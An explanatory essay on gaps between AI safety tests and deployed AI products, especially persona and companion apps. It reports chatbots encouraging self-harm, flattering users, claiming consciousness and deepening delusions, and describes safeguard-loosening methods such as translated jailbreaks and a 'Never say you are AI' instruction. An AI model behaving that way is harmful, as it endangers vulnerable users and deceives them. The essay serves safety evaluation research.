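# Do AI Safety Evaluations Test the Systems That Harm Users?

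## AI models, the products built on them, and what a sampling frame is

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves in ways that could hurt people, such as explaining how to make a weapon or encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. Companies, government institutes and academics run these tests, and much of their effort goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The public mostly uses AI through products that companies build on top of models. These include general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and persona apps, in which users talk with an AI character for companionship or role-play.

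A model can therefore pass its safety tests while an untested app built on it harms someone. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Evaluators question it about self-harm and it answers well. A small company then downloads it, trains it further on romantic role-play and uses it to run ten thousand chatbot characters, one of which tells a 15-year-old girl to stop eating. The evaluators' result is still correct for the original model, but they didn't test the modified model or the app she was using.

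The girl is invented, but real lawsuits make similar accusations. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that chatbots on Character.AI, a persona app, encouraged users to starve themselves and to self-harm. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that the complaint describes conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children. The company has since added safety measures, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company is now bankrupt. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit against OpenAI over a general-purpose assistant, alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. The allegations in two lawsuits cannot show which kind of product does more harm.

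### One conversation, layer by layer

If the fifteen-year-old types that she has eaten nothing since Tuesday, the reply depends on at least six layers of the app.

The bottom layer is the base model, on which the company builds its product. Character.AI began by training its own. In August 2024 it announced that it would make more use of other firms' models alongside its own and put more resources into the later stages of training (quoted in Willison, 2024). Its chief executive later told Wired that the company relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, Futurism reported. Not every companion runs on an open-weight model; the one in *Mikasa* (2026) works through OpenAI's developer interface.

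The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples to change how the model behaves. Companies publish little about this, but Meta has given an unusually full account. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took Llama 3.1 through 15 versions for the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each round, people compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. The team trained a scoring model to predict those choices, and trained the chat model to get higher scores. After the public launch, the team also ran week-long trials on randomly chosen users to see whether a new version made them talk more. Seven of eight versions did, and the best one raised a measure of how deeply users engaged by 19.4%.

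The team filtered its training conversations for safety, but its stated goal was engagement. Annotators also checked throughout for "false refusals", cases where the model declines something it should have gone along with. The last version may have been safer or less safe than Llama 3.1, and testing Llama 3.1 would not show which. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) write in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* that many platforms fine-tune for consistent personas and less restricted dialogue, including sexual dialogue. They say this may undermine the base model's safeguards.

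The third layer is plain text: the character description. Users write most of these, and one platform can hold hundreds of thousands. In Meta's system the chat model never receives the girl's message by itself. Its input is

[system prompt, character instructions, conversation history]

where the system prompt is the company's own standing instructions. Her remark about food is the last line of a long document, and the model's task is to continue that document. A strict ballet teacher and a kindly nurse would continue it differently. Meta trained for exactly this kind of obedience to the character, and violations of instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the project. Whether that helps the girl depends on what the character's author wrote.

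Memory features add more text to the prompt. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families, explains that characters draw on recent chats and that users can pick facts for them to keep permanently. *Mikasa* describes a mechanism that is probably typical. The software stores past events and preferences in a database, searches for the entries closest in meaning to the current conversation, and inserts them into the prompt. The model therefore receives different inputs when two people send the same sentence to the same character, or when one person sends it in her first week and again in her third month.

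Filters are separate programs that screen what the user sends and what the model returns. They can make a product safer than its model. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, found that Meta's general-purpose assistant blocks harmful requests before the model can respond. Filters can also be applied inconsistently. Some character platforms let users choose which model answers them, and Digital Watch's *Australian regulator warns AI companions expose children to serious online risks* summarises an official finding that most of the companion services reviewed did not consistently monitor inputs or outputs across all their models.

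The age check determines whether the girl can type anything. The Australian review covered Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi from July to September 2025 (eSafety, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*). None had robust age verification. eSafety reports that Character.AI later introduced age checks for Australian users and Chub AI withdrew from the country. Character.AI had already announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Under the resulting procedure, according to Internet Matters, anyone who wants to chat takes a selfie, and the company may ask for an identity document if the selfie leaves their age unclear.

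A model-level test examines a model alone, usually through a developer's interface, while a product-level test examines the service as users encounter it. Some tests fall in between, such as *CompanionSafe* (2026), in which one model plays a user and is instructed to apply pressure on a particular safety topic. The model under test receives only a character card, the dialogue so far and a cue to respond. The table shows what each kind of test covers.

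| Layer | Base model alone | Model with character card and dialogue | The app itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | Only if the app uses the same one | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | Only if the evaluator has the app's own model | Yes |
| Character description | No | Imitated | Yes, for the characters the tester picks |
| Memory | No | In part, as dialogue history | Only if the tester builds up a history |
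| Filters | Sometimes a thin version | No | Yes |
| Age check | No | No | Only if the tester tries to get past it |

The right-hand column also has gaps. Wei and colleagues tested 16 live platforms, but they opened a new chat for every question so that earlier exchanges would not affect the answer. This is sensible experimental practice, but it excludes the user's accumulated history from the test.

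The gap between model and product also exists outside persona apps. Steel and colleagues compared ChatGPT's app with OpenAI's developer interface and found that the app was serving a different model from the one they had tested through the interface, mostly a smaller one and sometimes a stronger one. The app gave safer answers, but they could not tell whether this was because of the model or the protections around it.

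### The list that evaluators draw from

In survey statistics, the target population is everything one wants to draw a conclusion about, which here means the AI systems that people use. The sampling frame is the list from which one picks the sample. Lohr, in *Coverage and Sampling*, gives a telephone directory as an example. Undercoverage occurs when the frame leaves out part of the target population, such as people without a listed number.

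AI evaluators seldom write down their sampling frame, and convenience shapes it. A model with a public developer interface is easy to test in bulk. Meta's assistant had no such interface when Steel and colleagues audited it, so they could test it only as a consumer app. For their study of persona apps, Wei and colleagues started from a website that ranks AI services by monthly visits and took 16 of the most popular in its character category. They left out services like Replika, which offer one private companion instead of a public catalogue, so their results cover one kind of persona app.

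Running more tests on the same systems does not fix undercoverage. *Total Survey Error framework*, a course text, gives the example of a firm with an outdated staff list. The list has ten names, but it omits two recent hires and includes two people who have left. Average earnings are 1,515 for the people on the list and 1,475 for current staff. A researcher who interviews all ten people on the list still gets 1,515, because the error is in the list. In AI, the equivalent of the departed staff would be a model that evaluators keep testing after the products have switched to another.

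The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let *u* be the share of users whose systems are off the list, *C* the rate of harm among users of covered systems, and *U* the rate among users of uncovered ones. The true rate is a weighted average, (1 − *u*) × *C* + *u* × *U*. An evaluator who looks only at covered systems reports *C*. Subtract the true rate from *C* and what remains is

error = *u* × (*C* − *U*)

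or, in words, the uncovered share times the difference between the covered rate and the uncovered rate.

*Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users* (Hsia, Zhao and Town, 2020) applied this formula to a large American telephone survey on health, to estimate the error if the survey moved online and lost the 15.0% of adults who did not use the internet. Among internet users, 14.8% reported fair or poor health, compared with 38.2% of the rest. The error is 0.15 × (14.8 − 38.2), or about −3.5 percentage points, so a web survey would make the country look healthier than it is. But internet users binge drink more (18.6% against 9.0%), so a web survey would overstate binge drinking by 1.4 points. Undercoverage can therefore overstate harm as well as hide it. If the untested AI products were the safer ones, tests of the others would exaggerate the danger.

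In an invented example, 80 million people use AI systems that evaluators test, and 1 in 10,000 of them comes to harm. Another 20 million use systems that nobody tests, and 5 in 10,000 of them come to harm.

| | Users | Harmed per 10,000 | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested systems | 80 million | 1 | 8,000 |
| Untested systems | 20 million | 5 | 10,000 |
| All | 100 million | 1.8 | 18,000 |

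A fifth of the users account for more than half of the harm. Even perfect tests of the first group would give a rate of 1 per 10,000 when the true rate is 1.8. The formula gives the same gap: 0.2 × (1 − 5) = −0.8.

The worry about untested apps is weaker under other assumptions. If the untested systems had one million of the hundred million users, at the same fivefold rate, the error would shrink to −0.04 and they would account for 500 of the 10,400 people harmed. If both groups had the same rate, the error would be zero however many apps went untested. Anyone who claims that evaluations miss most of the harm therefore needs evidence of both the untested systems' share of use and the difference in rates, and a count of untested apps doesn't provide either.

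The example also overstates what the tests measure by treating them as measures of harm to people. They usually measure an unsafe-response rate, the share of test questions that a system answers in a way judged unsafe. To estimate a rate of harm from this, an evaluator would also need to know who asks such questions, how often, in what state of mind, and what they do afterwards. Even an evaluator who corrected every flaw in the list would still need that information.

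### Most people, highest rate, gravest harm

"Where do users come to harm?" can mean which systems harm the most people, which harm the largest fraction of their users, or which do the worst damage to those they harm. In the invented example, untested systems harm more people than tested ones and a larger fraction of their users. If the rate for tested systems rose from 1 to 3 per 10,000, they would harm 24,000 people and untested systems 10,000, but a user of an untested system would still run the higher risk. A parent choosing an app for a child would want to know the rate, while a health ministry deciding where to spend its money would start from the number of people harmed.

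Rates of harm also depend on how one measures exposure, meaning how much people use a system. If users of the untested apps spend five times as many hours on them as other users spend on tested systems, a rate of harm five times as high per person is the same rate per hour. This might mean that the apps are no more dangerous per hour and people just use them for longer, but the long hours might equally be part of the harm.

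Severity is hard to add up. A bad night and a death are both harms, and to total them someone has to judge how many of one equal the other. Assessing severity also means considering harms that have not happened yet, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, and past counts are a poor guide to those. Two people could agree on every number in the tables above and still disagree about what to test first, because one of them gives most weight to the worst case.

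### Waiting for reports and going to look

Drug safety offers two models for collecting these quantities. One is passive surveillance, which means waiting for reports. In the United States, doctors and pharmacists who suspect that a medicine has hurt a patient can voluntarily report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many cases never reach the agency, and it can't tell from the reports how many people took the drug without trouble. Passive surveillance works worst for harms that are common even without the drug. If a pill causes heart attacks in older patients, each doctor sees an older patient with a heart attack and may have no reason to report it.

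Active surveillance means looking for harm without waiting for someone to report it. In 2008 the FDA launched its Sentinel Initiative, which Managed Healthcare Executive's *Safety surveillance to transform drug development and oversight* (2008) describes as a system of links to health databases covering millions of patients. With records like these, investigators can compare people who took the pill with similar people who did not, even if no doctor suspected it.

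Most public knowledge of harm from chatbots is gathered passively, from lawsuits, news stories, and databases of incidents (reported events in which an AI system is said to have contributed to harm). Steel and colleagues point out that when a chatbot harms a user, often no one else learns of it. Product-level tests are active, and so were the Australian regulator's notices, which required companies to answer questions. But tests find unsafe replies and questionnaires find missing safeguards, and neither method identifies injured people. The closest equivalent to Sentinel would be a search through users' conversations, combined with some record of what happened to those users. The companies hold the conversations. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta's team logged and analysed millions of real ones to make its characters more engaging.

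Because the evidence is incomplete, people who study AI safety can draw different conclusions from the same cases about what evaluators should test. One view is that the sampling frame leaves out the most harmful products, especially persona apps built on fine-tuned open-weight models, and that evaluators should add them. A second view is that evaluators test the right products, the widely used assistants, but use short, tidy exchanges instead of the long, emotional conversations in which people come to harm. A third view is that evaluators should test the most capable models first, regardless of today's counts, because the gravest harms depend on what a model can do.

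## The view that safety tests leave out the most harmful apps

According to this view, evaluators choose systems that are well known and easy to reach through a developer's interface. A role-play app running a modified open-weight model is usually neither, so it doesn't get tested. Its maker earns more when people keep talking, and so has a reason to train away refusals and offer characters who go along with whatever the user wants. If makers act on that reason, the untested apps are less safe than the tested systems, and published results make the AI that people use look safer than it is.

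Safety tests can miss the most harmful apps without anyone being careless. The argument holds only if many people use untested systems (a large *u* in the undercoverage formula) and those people are harmed at a higher rate than users of tested systems (*U* above *C*). An inventory of what evaluators test can show which systems are left out, but not how many people use them or how often those users are harmed.

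### What gets onto the list

The selection rules of three large testing programmes mostly fit the first step. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, runs AILuminate, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that grades chat systems on 12 kinds of hazard. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it chose vendors "of the greatest public interest" for the first version and worked with them to pick a cutting-edge model and a more accessible one. Sponsors could also opt in. At Stanford, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) picked 24 models for *HELM Safety* by their scores on popular capability benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, concentrates on the most capable models. It has tested more than 30 of them and depends on developers' willingness to work with it.

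The largest persona apps are widely used, contrary to the claim that such apps are obscure. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports that Character.AI has 20 million monthly users. These programmes leave out such apps because they select leading general-purpose models, and a companion app is neither general-purpose nor a model.

The table below covers six programmes that published or updated results in 2025 or 2026, compared several companies' systems and described what they tested. Three are described above. The fourth, *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), tested commercial models with 250 prompts. The fifth is AISI's *RealityTest*, a 2026 benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI. The sixth is *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study of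 extremism carried out at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and funded by AISI. The six were chosen deliberately, so they can't be used to calculate a percentage for the whole field. The table also leaves out system cards, the safety reports that developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish about their own models.

| Programme | Systems | Bare model | Consumer product | Fine-tuned derivative | Companion or other third-party app |
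|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0, English (MLCommons) | 15 | Yes | No, though some had filters added | No | No |
| HELM Safety (Kaiyom and colleagues; later versions) | 24, later 81 | Yes | No | A specialised medical model | No |
| Frontier testing (AISI) | Over 30 | Yes | No | Its own, for research on persuasion | No, but it studied users |
| RealityTest (AISI) | 23 | Yes, inside written scenarios | No | None reported | Simulated |
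| Aymara matrix (Contreras) | 20 | Yes | No | None reported | No |
| Extremism study (Dukić and colleagues) | 10 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Five of the six never tested a persona app, and some deliberately tested the model by itself. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* records that HELM Safety ran its 81 models without a system prompt, which is where an app's maker describes the character. The tests did cover at least one specialised model, since a run list from Stanford (2025) includes Palmyra-Med, a medical model from the company Writer.

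AISI came closest to studying persona apps when it studied their users. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes researchers following a Reddit forum for Character.AI users during a service outage. Posts jumped from about 33 an hour to roughly 30 times that, and many users described anxiety, lost sleep and other symptoms they likened to withdrawal. The posts are evidence of attachment to the app, but they don't show what the characters had been saying. AISI runs its capability and safeguard tests through developers' interfaces, sometimes with different safeguards from those the public gets.

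AILuminate's rules would in principle allow a persona app to be tested, because MLCommons defines a system under test as everything between the user's prompt and the reply, including filters. Filters can change the grade: in the English edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large earns "Fair" through the developer's interface and "Good" with output moderation added. But the test sends one message at a time, so it would miss a relationship that builds over weeks. It also counts erotic chat with the user as a violation, so an app that sells romantic role-play to adults would fail for doing what its customers pay for. Testing such apps would first require a different standard, which is a fair reason for leaving them out, but the gap in testing remains.

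Companies can also keep their systems out of a benchmark. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems that qualified but whose providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. One was NVIDIA's modified version of Meta's Llama, the kind of derivative that proponents of the first view worry about.

When MLCommons announced its policy on which systems to include, it wrote that it needs to cover as many language models on the market as possible. Since then it has mainly added languages and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Its draft *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covers 39 systems "from leading vendors" but does not name them. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* announces that the software went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, so HELM is unlikely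 to add a new category of system.

The summaries that policymakers read reflect the same choice of systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI models "perform well on safety tests under normal conditions", citing AILuminate grades for several frontier models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies, used HELM Safety scores for one flagship model per company. For Meta, it used the score for Llama 4 Maverick, which provides little information about the engagement-trained characters Meta built from Llama 3.1.

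Still, researchers do test persona apps, though mostly in one-off projects. Besides the study by Wei and colleagues, at least three more appeared between May and October 2026. Some of the groundwork is very new. In June 2026, in *AICompanionBench*, Ren and Ebrahimi (2026) published 2,123 real Replika conversations labelled by type of harm, to their knowledge the first public dataset of its kind. They collected the conversations from Reddit, where users choose what to post, so the dataset can't show how often Replika conversations are harmful. They used it to test how well 20 language models detect unsafe conversations.

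### Whether the missing apps are worse

An app's maker may be able to loosen a model's behaviour without retraining it. In *RealityTest*, AISI's researchers gave models realistic questions from users who wondered whether they were talking to a machine. When asked directly, the text models admitted being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the system prompt. Admissions fell to between 3% and 27% across all models, and Claude Opus dropped from close to 90% to below 5%. The maker of a companion app has an obvious commercial reason to include such a sentence, and a test without it would give a misleadingly good result.

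That experiment shows that safeguards are easy to loosen, at least for this one behaviour. It is less certain that makers generally loosen them. Lawsuits and regulators also give makers reasons to tighten safeguards, and Character.AI announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s. Makers of general-purpose assistants have commercial reasons to please their users too. If the incentive argument is right, the groups should differ, but someone has to measure the difference.

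To test responses to extremism, Dukić and colleagues sent ten chatbots, including companions, a series of increasingly serious prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and coded about 1,800 replies. Arya, the chatbot of the far-right-friendly platform Gab, gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180. Among mainstream systems, one reply in 30 was high-risk. If the other nine chatbots all count as mainstream, they gave about 54 high-risk replies in total, and Arya produced three-quarters of all the high-risk replies in the study. Among the mainstream systems, companions carried higher risk than general-purpose assistants and more often validated what the user said.

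This is good evidence that a chatbot outside the usual lists can be far worse than the ones on them, but it is weaker evidence about persona apps. That is because the extreme result came from a political platform's chatbot, and the gap between companions and mainstream assistants was a separate, less extreme finding.

The results for companion apps and general-purpose assistants overlap more when the subject is personal crisis. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared Replika and three Character.AI characters (a bully, a friend and a therapist) with general-purpose assistants. Simulated users moved from an "ideation" stage to a "planning" stage of crisis. By the planning stage, 70–100% of trials with the companions produced what the study classed as high-intensity harm, depending on the simulated user. Gemini, GPT and Claude did better, but Grok, also a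 general-purpose assistant, was among the worst performers, reaching 100% for every simulated user at the planning stage. Safety tests do cover Grok. Grok-4 had the lowest average HELM Safety score of the six flagship models that the Future of Life Institute listed.

The persona-app studies suggest why ordinary benchmarks might miss the problem. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* ran nine simulated users through 25 scenarios on Character.AI and found 35.7% of replies harmful. Replies were harmful more often, 60.3% of the time, when a user voiced an intention to do something risky and the character mirrored and supported the feeling. Many safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses explicitly harmful requests, and a character can pass them while warmly agreeing with someone who plans to hurt herself. There is no comparable figure for an assistant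 on the same scenarios, so the 35.7% can't be used to calculate the difference between *C* and *U*.

### Cash machines, drug trials and pulse oximeters

Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, makes a more general argument about what tests leave out. Several studies of red-teaming (attacking a system with hostile prompts to find its failures) report that automated methods find more failures than people do, and more cheaply. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, replies that these comparisons take place within a threat model, the list of harms, attacks and settings that a benchmark's makers fixed in advance. Automation speeds up the search of that list but doesn't reveal missing entries. Gaikwad's "threat-model coverage gap" is the difference between the population the makers wrote the threat model for and the population that uses the system.

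The first precedent is from cryptography. According to Gaikwad, academic cryptographers judged a system by the strength of its mathematics for about two decades. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against banks' cash machines and found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics. The systems failed because of faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploitable procedures. Later kinds of attack, such as working out a secret key from how long a chip takes to calculate or how much current it draws, also came from outside the mathematical community.

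The medical precedents are about who took part in the tests. From 1977 to 1993, the FDA kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so researchers set doses and recorded side effects using mostly male groups. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through a fingertip, mainly on people with light skin. In 2020, a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Other researchers had documented the effect in 2005, but no fix followed.

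The cash machine is the closest match for persona apps, because the cryptographers had tested a sound component but the bank's customers used a whole product. Drug trials and oximeters are more like testing AI in English and releasing it to everyone. All three cases show that a valid test can miss a serious problem for decades. But because Gaikwad picked them for omissions that turned out to matter, they can't show how often an untested group turns out to be much like the tested one.

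Gaikwad then makes three claims about AI. The first is that benchmarks reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, who today mostly work in English and in Western institutions. The second is that tests built from a list of harms rarely reveal harms the list omits. The third is that automation working from the same list can't supply the missing harms. To support the second claim, Gaikwad cites MM-ART, an automated method that found up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single English messages. Because that comparison changes both the language and the length, it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from language.

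Gaikwad also ran a cleaner test, putting 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped 25 copyright requests because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so those requests measured ability.

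| Type of request | English | Five other languages together |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 of 50 | 11 of 250 (4.4%) |
| Contextual | 0 of 25 | 24 of 125 (19.2%) |
| Both | 0 of 75 | 35 of 375 (9.3%) |

If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in that direction about 0.13% of the time (p = 0.0013). This p-value is probably too low, because the calculation treats the 375 answers as independent when they come from the same 75 requests in five translations. The pattern does not depend on pooling the translations. Tagalog had the fewest unsafe answers of the five, 5 of 75, and comparing it alone with English still gives a one-sided p of about 0.03.

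The labels are a bigger worry. No Yoruba speaker checked the six answers labelled unsafe that produced that language's 24% rate on contextual requests, and Gaikwad acknowledges that the probe can't separate cultural differences from bad translation or labelling errors. The labeller may be unreliable in English too. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, tested Llama-Guard-3-1B and two related filters on English prompts about schoolwork, and each missed about half of the unsafe ones. Kong's filters classified users' prompts and Gaikwad's classified a model's answers, so the error rates don't transfer, but the 0 of 75 result may partly reflect unsafe answers the labeller missed. Gaikwad calls the figures for other languages a lower bound because machine translation strips out slang and local references, but because the labels are unchecked, the figures could be too high or too low.

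None of this tests a product. AILuminate lists Llama 3.1 8B with a grade of "Good", so the probe found untested inputs to a tested system. The same reasoning applies to persona apps, because testing Llama in English doesn't show how it behaves in Yoruba or after a company has trained it on romance. The 9.3% figure does not apply to those apps, because safety training in English may fail to carry over to Yoruba, whereas an app's maker changes the model on purpose and may add filters that make it safer. The equivalent experiment would put the same requests to a base model and to the app built on it. *RealityTest* does something similar for one sentence of instruction and one behaviour.

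Gaikwad names results that would count against the thesis. For example, if the harms that English benchmarks miss were spread evenly across languages, the claim that the omissions follow a pattern would fail. This test can be adapted to products, where the claim would fail if persona apps and assistants gave unsafe answers at similar rates to the same users in the same situations. Grok's results give some reason to think that the difference may be between companies as much as between types of app.

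### Whether incidents will correct the tests

One objection is that evaluators don't need to foresee every harm, because when an untested app hurts someone, the case becomes public, developers patch their models and evaluators add the harm to their benchmarks.

Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent. In 2023 other researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time using languages other than English, and the 9.3% in Gaikwad's probe is consistent with developers having learned from such failures. The two figures come from different models and attacks, though, so the drop doesn't measure progress. But a harm has to be reported before anyone can patch it, and Gaikwad replies that reporting depends on who the victim is, what language they use and which institution will listen. Incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Faster patching therefore improves protection against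 the harms that already get noticed.

The reply is only partly convincing for persona apps. Character.AI's alleged victims reached American courts and newspapers, but a user of a small app with no press coverage has fewer ways to draw attention to harm. British law also leaves a gap. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) warned that many companion apps fall outside the Online Safety Act because they are not search engines, pornography sites or services where users meet one another. Makers of apps outside the Act don't have its safety duties.

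Gaikwad doesn't discuss a further problem, which is that a reported incident can lead evaluators to add a harm to their list without adding the product that caused it. To turn incidents into tests, Kong searched two incident databases, found 90 relevant cases involving children, and used 13 about education to generate 65 unsafe prompts. Kong then tested three Llama Guard filters on these prompts, but didn't test any app that a child might use. It is useful to know where the filters failed, but the apps in the incident reports could have remained unchanged.

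Gaikwad proposes funding evaluators who are independent of developers every year and requiring every benchmark to state what it excludes. Some of this has begun. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons commissioned Tattle, an organisation in India, to write Hindi prompts. AISI funded the extremism study by Dukić and colleagues. Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* announces another AISI grant, to examine the design of companion apps. Grants like these can let evaluators test persona apps before anyone files a complaint, although a single study will go out of date when an app switches models.

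## The view that the right products are tested in the wrong conditions

Grants for testing persona apps will not reveal much if the tests are poor at detecting harm. People who hold the second view think poor tests are the main problem. They think evaluators are right to concentrate on the big general-purpose assistants, because so many people confide in them, and lawsuits over ChatGPT allege that some of those people died as a result. But they object that an evaluator typically sends one question, with no information about who is asking, and grades one reply, while the person at risk may have talked to the assistant every night for months.

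In the undercoverage formula, this objection applies to *C*, the rate of harm on the systems that evaluators already cover. In the earlier invented example, 80 million people used tested systems and 20 million used untested ones. If evaluators underestimate the rate on the tested systems by 1 in 10,000, they miss 8,000 injured people, compared with 2,000 for the same error on the untested systems.

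### Acceptable replies that add up to harm

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this argument most fully in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. They use "interaction harms" to mean damage that builds up through repeated contact, such as unhealthy attachment or over-reliance. They criticize most safety tests for grading single replies, treating all users as alike, and measuring what the model wrote but not how it affected the reader. Tests with longer conversations did exist, but they mostly imitated attackers trying to trick the model rather than users such as a lonely person asking for company.

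They describe two ways in which a test of single replies can miss such harm, and call the first compositional. Suppose a man tells an assistant about a row with his sister. The assistant sympathises, says he deserved better and offers to listen whenever he likes. A grader would pass that reply, and probably should. The man comes back most nights to talk about his sister, then a colleague, then his wife, and gets much the same answer. After 200 of these conversations, he has been told each time that someone else was in the wrong, and he has stopped phoning his friends. A grader who read the replies one at a time would pass every one.

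The second kind is emergent, meaning that the bad behaviour appears only after several turns. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), reviewers read conversations between delusional users and OpenAI's models. They noted that GPT-4o "would become more and more sycophantic" and that in one conversation it claimed consciousness "at a certain point". The same thing can happen with real users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who showed a chatbot articles and other people's accounts as evidence that it was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked to suppress.

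Long use also raises the risk through repetition. If a model gives a dangerous reply to 1% of risky messages, a single-question test will measure a rate of 1%. Someone who sends 200 such messages has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of getting at least one dangerous reply. This calculation assumes that the replies are independent, but the model reads its own earlier replies, so one dangerous reply may make the next more likely.

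A chatbot can also fail in long conversations by withdrawing from the user. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of suicide risk. Clinical best practice is the opposite, because a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take such withdrawal as rejection.

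### What the grader knows about the user

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that all users are alike by keeping the replies the same and changing the information given to the grader. The researchers used 2,700 Reddit posts to derive 48 questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Health and finance professionals then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

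GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a client whose profile it was given. The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when the profile described a highly vulnerable user. For moderately vulnerable users, the score fell by about a point for answers about health and barely changed for answers about money. For the least vulnerable users, it stayed the same or rose slightly, so grading without information about the user can be too strict as well as too lenient.

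Real users often say something about themselves, which might help the model adjust its advice. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. With more facts, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below what the grader gave without the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals thought most relevant and the ones that ordinary users said they would mention. The two groups mostly picked the same facts, so users mentioning the wrong ones doesn't explain the remaining gap.

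The direction of this result is easy to believe. Advice to eat 500 fewer calories a day suits many adults but could be dangerous for someone recovering from anorexia. The size of the drop is much less certain, because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against those of human experts. They are somewhat reassured that the pattern held across three models and two subject areas. But o3 graded all the answers, and it would produce the same pattern if it marked answers down whenever the user profile was vulnerable.

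*Safe for Whom?* also tests models rather than consumer products, and uses single questions. The researchers fixed a setting that controls how varied the replies are. Consumer apps don't normally offer this setting, so the researchers presumably used developers' interfaces. The test didn't use the memory features of ChatGPT or Claude. With memory, an assistant might already know about the user's debts or illness and give better advice.

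### Two tests from 2026

mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) introduced mPACT, a set of tests that clinicians both wrote and graded. The suicide test has 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 licensed clinicians, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. Axios counts six models, of which GeekWire names five: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Mistral Medium 3. These are names of models, which suggests a model-level test, but mpathic's announcement doesn't say whether the clinicians used the consumer apps or a developer's interface.

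The models mostly avoided harmful replies about suicide, especially when the user was explicit. They did worse on eating disorders, where people tend to present the danger as discipline or healthy living. In an example from GeekWire, a user mentioned adding a laxative to a protein smoothie, and the model's reply called it a "smart mom move" and asked which brand. GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding harm in the suicide test but the most likely to give harmful or risky information in the eating-disorder test, so a good result on one subject is weak evidence about another.

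AI labs pay mpathic to help improve their models' behaviour in conversations like these. The company discloses this and says it applies the same standards to everyone, but it still has a commercial interest in the results, since good scores please its clients and bad ones give them a reason to buy its services. One of its founders told Axios that advice tends to get worse in extended conversations. mpathic says much the same about misinformation in its announcement but doesn't give figures by conversation length, so readers can't yet tell from mPACT how much length matters.

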